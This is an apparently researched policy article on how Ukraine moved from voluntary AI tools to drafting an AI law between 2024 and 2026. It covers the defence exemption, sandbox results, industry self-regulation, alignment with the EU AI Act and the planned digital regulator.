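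Mysyshyn was concerned about accountability. The law of armed conflict assumes a clear human chain of command. If an AI-guided weapon kills civilians, it may be unclear whether the commander, the developer or the state is responsible. Ukrainian developers emphasise that people keep control of decisions to kill, but she wrote that battlefield pressure was testing this principle. Recognition systems also make mistakes, particularly when their data are poor or an enemy has manipulated them. She proposed dedicated test environments for military AI, with legal limits and outside evaluators.

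Petriv and Spesyvtseva wanted the law to state that a human makes the final decision. They would prohibit full autonomy in critical situations and require simulation tests and records of what AI systems decide. Their examples come more from security work, such as checking people at the border, than from combat.

These proposals would burden the military to very different degrees. A ban on full autonomy could matter at the front, where Russian jamming can cut the connection between a drone and its pilot. A record of who approved an attack would take some engineering work but would give Russia little advantage. The ministry does not distinguish between such rules in its argument.

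The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine, requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. According to The Cairo Review, Brave1, the state's platform for defence technology, already assesses projects for compliance with humanitarian law. Fedorov's description of the sector as "unregulated" is therefore an exaggeration, though it is unclear whether a bad assessment can stop a project.

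The convention the ministry wanted may be a long way off. *Navigating the AI frontier* (2025), an article in the Journal of Strategic Studies, concludes that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, partly because the war has blurred the line between the military and civilian sectors. Ukrainian officials' careers show this overlap. Fedorov became minister of defence in January 2026, and Tsvok previously held the government's top civilian AI post. D'Anieri judged that innovation had "won out" for Fedorov, who has spoken publicly about fully autonomous defences at the front.

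The exclusion is compatible with the AI Act, which also exempts military systems. But the EU's exemption depends on what a system is used for. As Petriv and Spesyvtseva explained, a military system comes under the Act when someone also uses it for law enforcement, public safety or humanitarian work, and that user must ensure it complies. The white paper exempts the "defence sector" but does not specify what happens when a product leaves it. If an EU member state's army passed face recognition software to the police, the Act would apply. In Ukraine, during the first stage, the police would have to follow only existing law, mainly on personal data.

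Mysyshyn feared that tools developed for the war would later be used to watch journalists, dissidents or minorities. She pointed to a draft law from Ukraine's interior ministry for a national video monitoring system. The system would identify people by their faces in real time, in places including schools and hospitals, and keep personal data for up to 15 years. Because it is civilian, the defence exclusion would not cover it, but no AI law would restrict it either. The AI Act, by contrast, prohibits the police from using real-time face recognition in public places except in a few specified situations. Adopting the Act would bring these limits into Ukrainian law, but public bodies can acquire the technology before then.

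## From voluntary tools to a draft law, 2024 to December 2026

In the white paper, the ministry planned to start drafting a law once the EU had adopted the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks after the paper appeared. The ministry's targets, shown in a chart, were for the Ukrainian draft to contain 20% of the Act in 2026 and 50% in 2027.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. If the ministry was counting articles, the Act's list of banned practices makes up less than 1% of the total (one article out of 113), while the rules for high-risk systems make up 39%. A draft containing a fifth of the Act could therefore affect many AI developers or almost none. The percentages also describe only a draft, so companies can't work out from them when any rule would become binding or when the other half of the Act would follow.

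### Changing dates for the law

Officials have since given several other dates, for different steps.

| When | Who | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The ministry, in the white paper | 20% of the Act in the draft law in 2026, 50% in 2027 |
| December 2024 | The ministry, at a public event | Start drafting in 2027 |
| October 2025 | The ministry | Self-regulation by 2027, alignment of legislation by 2030 |
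| April 2026 | The government, in its programme for adopting EU law | AI law by December 2028 |
| June 2026 | The ministry | Write the bill during 2026 |

The December 2024 plan delayed the law by putting off drafting until 2027, so under it no draft could have contained a fifth of the Act in 2026. Oleksandr Burmagin, a member of Ukraine's broadcasting council who moderated the event, explained the ministry's reasons in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry* (2024). The ministry wanted business and society to get used to responsible AI first. It also thought the EU might change its approach within a year or two, which would force Ukraine to rewrite anything it had adopted early.

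The October 2025 dates mostly restate the original plan. A preparatory stage of two to three years, counted from the roadmap or the white paper, would end between late 2025 and mid-2027, which is compatible with self-regulation "by 2027". The 2030 date was a useful addition because a half-complete draft in 2027 had implied that the rest would come later, with no date given.

Work on the bill then began in June 2026, earlier than the ministry had announced in December 2024. The white paper had promised the first fifth for 2026, so the plan slipped but largely recovered. It still looks late against the ministry's online timetable, which scheduled the law's development for 2023–2026.

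Taras Kachka, deputy prime minister for European integration, presented the government's date of December 2028 to parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026 and said an earlier law would be welcome, according to the committee's transcript. Another official explained that Ukraine could write and pass the law sooner, but that the government also needed time to create the regulator and to hire and train its staff.

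### The tools that appeared

The regulatory sandbox opened roughly on schedule. By June 2026 it had received 90 applications in a year, and 23 experts had audited 15 AI products, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). An earlier study counted 243 AI companies in Ukraine, so 90 applications suggests considerable interest, although some companies may have applied more than once.

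The results are harder to judge because the ministry's published figures do not include how many products it admitted, their levels of risk or what developers changed after an audit. According to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*, all 15 products "successfully passed". The products may already have been good, the experts may have helped to fix them, or the audit may have been easy. Without knowing what standard the experts applied, an EU customer has little reason to rely on the result.

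The ministry made less visible progress on adapting HUDERIA. It held workshops, and Ukraine's entry in the OECD database listed the adaptation as current work in December 2025. But the ministry does not appear to have published a Ukrainian version or the thresholds for its low, medium and high ratings. The sandbox therefore seems to have accepted applications for a year without the finished method meant to help choose between them.

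Companies took up the voluntary code in two steps. On 24 September 2024, a first group signed the *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*. It listed eight principles, including privacy, fairness, human oversight and respect for intellectual property. The signatories promised only to "make appropriate efforts" to follow them, but gave themselves three months to complete a code of conduct.

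By December 2025, 14 companies had signed the code. By June 2026, 14 companies, presumably the same ones, had founded Ukraine's first organisation for the ethical use of AI. Its members include Grammarly, the software developers MacPaw and SoftServe, and the ride-hailing company Uklon. This fits the ministry's wish for the industry to organise itself rather than join a body imposed from above.

The fourteen companies amount to about 6% of the 243 counted earlier, although some of them are large. Firms with well-known brands were the most likely to sign because they have the most to lose from a scandal. Neither the ministry nor the organisation appears to have published reports on whether members keep their promises, the question the white paper had left open.

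The ministry has delivered most on guidance. By June 2026, it counted 11 sets of recommendations. The OECD entry lists guides for developers, universities, schools, civil servants, the media, advertisers and people working with intellectual property. A ministry expert presented recommendations for lawyers at a September 2025 meeting, described in AmCham Ukraine's *Online Media & Communication Committee Meeting with Olha Kozub* (2025), but the OECD entry still listed them as unfinished that December. The ministry published advice on using AI for psychological support in September 2026, and by October it had also published rules for scientists, under which AI cannot be a co-author.

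The ministry has completed many guides, probably in part because they cost little to produce and need no participants. The number of people who follow them is unknown.

### The tools that did not

The ministry does not appear to have launched the legal advisory platform or the labelling scheme, both of which the directory Ukrainian Law Firms listed in 2024 as planned measures. The OECD entry of December 2025 and press accounts of the ministry's June 2026 review of the first stage mention neither.

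The missing platform matters because, under the white paper's plan, companies would have used it if the sandbox had no room for them. By June 2026, 75 of the 90 applications had not led to a completed audit. If the hypothetical Lviv company with the recruitment software had submitted one of those 75, it could have read the general guide for developers, but the guide for human resources was still being prepared at the end of 2025.

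The plan for NGOs to pass human rights complaints to large AI companies also seems to have gone no further. In 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described it as something the ministry "proposes". The ministry has an AI website with news and guidance, which fills part of the planned Responsible AI Centre's role, but there is no sign that companies can assess or label a product there.

### Closer ties with European institutions

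Ukraine signed the Framework Convention in May 2025. The first signatories, in 2024, were the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other countries. Signing expresses an intention to join, but a state takes on the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. In June 2026 the ministry still described Ukraine as having signed. EU officials had made clear in April 2024 that even ratifying the convention would not replace the AI Act.

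In July 2025 the ministry began a partnership under the EU4Digital Facility, a programme the European Commission supports, to get expert help with transposing the Act and designing a system of supervision. The first workshop, that October, included parliamentary staff and officials from the ombudsman's office, the Ministry of Defence and the electronic communications regulator, among others. The same month the ministry announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board. Only EU member states can vote there, so Ukraine can be an observer at most. Its officials can still hear how member states interpret the Act, which is useful because Ukraine will have to write a compatible law.

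The EU then turned its general demand into conditions. In March 2026 the Commission gave Ukraine its requirements for all groups of negotiating chapters, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). Kachka told the committee that the chapter on digital policy and media has two requirements: Ukraine must align its laws, including those on AI, with EU law and show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce them. The government's programme of 1 April 2026 therefore calls for a separate AI law.

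These conditions make December 2028 look like a risky date for passing the AI law. Kachka thought it realistic to finish the negotiations in 2028 and join the EU in 2030. If parliament passes the law in December 2028, the regulator will have had no chance to apply it by the time Ukraine has to show that it can. Drafting the bill in 2026 would leave time for that if parliament and the government act on it soon afterwards.

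### Copying a law that is changing

The EU has meanwhile amended the AI Act, which it expects Ukraine to copy. Ekonomichna Pravda reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission originally proposed a later date, August 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

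Other parts of the Act already apply. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2025. Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties, followed on 2 August 2026. An article for Ukrainian local authorities, *New EU rules on AI content transparency enter into force* (2026), also describes the duties of EU municipalities that use high-risk AI to allocate benefits or housing, but does not mention that the EU has postponed those duties.

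In European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), a research fellow at the think tank IER argued that the delay lets Ukraine prepare "without haste or excessive pressure on business". He warned that introducing strict rules too early could stifle the AI sector, and that ignoring European standards would close off an important market. He thought Ukraine had to align with the Act but could choose the timing.

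This is right about domestic law, but exporters get less relief. A Ukrainian company that sells recruitment software in the EU must meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, whatever parliament in Kyiv does. If Ukraine keeps to its own date of December 2028, the company will face strict rules in the EU a year before it faces them at home. The ministry wanted identical laws to prevent this divergence.

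The postponement also weakens one of the ministry's reasons for waiting, which was to learn from the mistakes of countries that regulated first. Nobody will have enforced the EU's high-risk rules before December 2027, so a bill written in 2026 can draw on the EU's debates about them but not on experience of enforcing them. Waiting still helped the drafters, because they now know the new dates and would have had to revise a bill based on the 2024 text.

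At the June 2026 committee meeting, members of parliament objected to simply copying the Act, for opposite reasons. Kira Rudyk said many European countries now considered it too restrictive, and she wanted Ukrainian companies to avoid its limits. Viktoriia Podhorna feared the Act would be out of date by 2028 and thought Ukraine might need to go further, particularly on job losses and disinformation. She suggested changing Ukrainian law at the same time as the EU changes its own.

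Kachka gave Rudyk little hope of an exemption. He compared accession to a game in which a player needs a certain score, preferably 100%, to reach the next level. He saw a trend towards deregulation in the EU but expected it to replace some rules with others, because existing rules are hard to give up. But he told Podhorna that the Act was mainly a way of making national systems compatible. He said Ukraine could have its own model as long as it worked with the EU's, which he compared to a plug fitting a European socket.

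These two answers are hard to combine. Ukraine could add rules on subjects the Act does not cover, such as support for people who lose their jobs, and still score 100%, but it could not drop the documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems, even if it found another way to protect the same rights. The Commission will decide how much variation it accepts, and Kachka said the Commission had given no clear indication that it wanted less than the Act requires.

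### The bill and the regulator

Parliament had already voted to add AI to the digital committee's responsibilities, with 287 votes in favour, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Rada decides to deal with AI*. The committee's working group on the bill first met in June 2026. Its more than 100 members include MPs, officials, NGOs and Ukrainian and foreign experts. Two years after publishing the white paper, and within the time it had planned for voluntary preparation, the ministry announced that Ukraine was "ready for clear legislative rules".

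By 8 September the group had worked through two sections with 15 articles and was discussing a third, on high-risk systems, as 24 Kanal reported in *Украина готовит закон об ИИ* ("Ukraine is preparing an AI law", 2026). Recruitment is on the proposed high-risk list, along with education, justice, critical infrastructure and emergency call handling, so the Lviv company's software would face binding requirements.

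The first section contains the bans. 24 Kanal listed six:

- manipulating people's minds;
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic position;
- predicting crimes solely from a person's profile;
- recognising emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by sensitive characteristics on the basis of biometric data;
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time.

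The original AI Act also bans social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of images to build face recognition databases. The news report mentions neither ban, possibly because it was incomplete.

According to 24 Kanal, the last ban on the list has an exception for cases connected with security and law enforcement. The EU allows the police only a few exceptions, such as searching for a missing person. If the Ukrainian exception is as broad as it sounds, the Commission would have good reason to object, because the exception would permit most of what the EU prohibits, including much of the live face recognition that the interior ministry wants for its video monitoring system.

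In other respects the bill may go beyond the Act. The working group wants to establish legal responsibility for incidents that harm people or property, which lawyers at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law had called for. It is also paying special attention to security and defence because the EU's law does not cover military AI. The bill could include some rules for the military or a more careful exemption, but 24 Kanal did not report which the group prefers.

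Officials want to expand NKEK, the existing electronic communications regulator, into a single digital regulator, which partly answers the ministry's old objection that Ukraine could not afford a regulator. It would supervise online services under Ukraine's version of the Digital Services Act, and perhaps AI. The EU requires regulators to be independent but does not require a single body. Volodymyr Ariev, an opposition member of the committee, wanted to set up this regulator first because he expected that creating many agencies and merging them later would only enlarge the bureaucracy.

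This should cost less than founding a new authority, though the government would still have to find AI specialists. Under the draft, the digital regulator would supervise general-purpose models, while existing authorities would supervise their own industries. The National Bank, for example, would be responsible for finance. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so the Ukrainian regulator would presumably lose that task if Ukraine joined. It would still help the other authorities apply the rules consistently.

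24 Kanal's report names NKEK separately, as the authority for electronic communications, so it is unclear whether the working group has accepted the plan to turn NKEK into the digital regulator. In June an official said the government was willing to add AI to the new body's duties if everyone agreed.

The ministry's leadership changed while this work was under way. The new minister, Ferchuk, presented five priorities to the committee on 20 August 2026, according to the meeting's transcript. AI regulation is not among them. The closest is expanding AI in public services, and Ferchuk wants to measure progress by Ukraine's position in international AI readiness rankings at the end of 2027. Olha Krevska now has Ionan's former responsibility for European integration.

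Ferchuk also said the ministry was still developing its AI strategy for the period to 2030. Fedorov had promised in June 2025 that the strategy would cover regulation in more detail. A tool the ministry is testing with the Ministry of Energy and the National Bank may be more immediately useful for the bill. It uses AI to compare Ukrainian laws with EU laws and produces a table of differences for an expert to check.

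A complete text titled *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* ("Draft Law of Ukraine on Artificial Intelligence") appeared on a website about constitutional law in May 2026, before the working group first met. It seems to be an individual's proposal, and there is no evidence that the group adopted it. The group had until the end of 2026 to write a draft law. It does not appear to have published a full draft, and no official AI bill appears to have reached parliament's register by early December.
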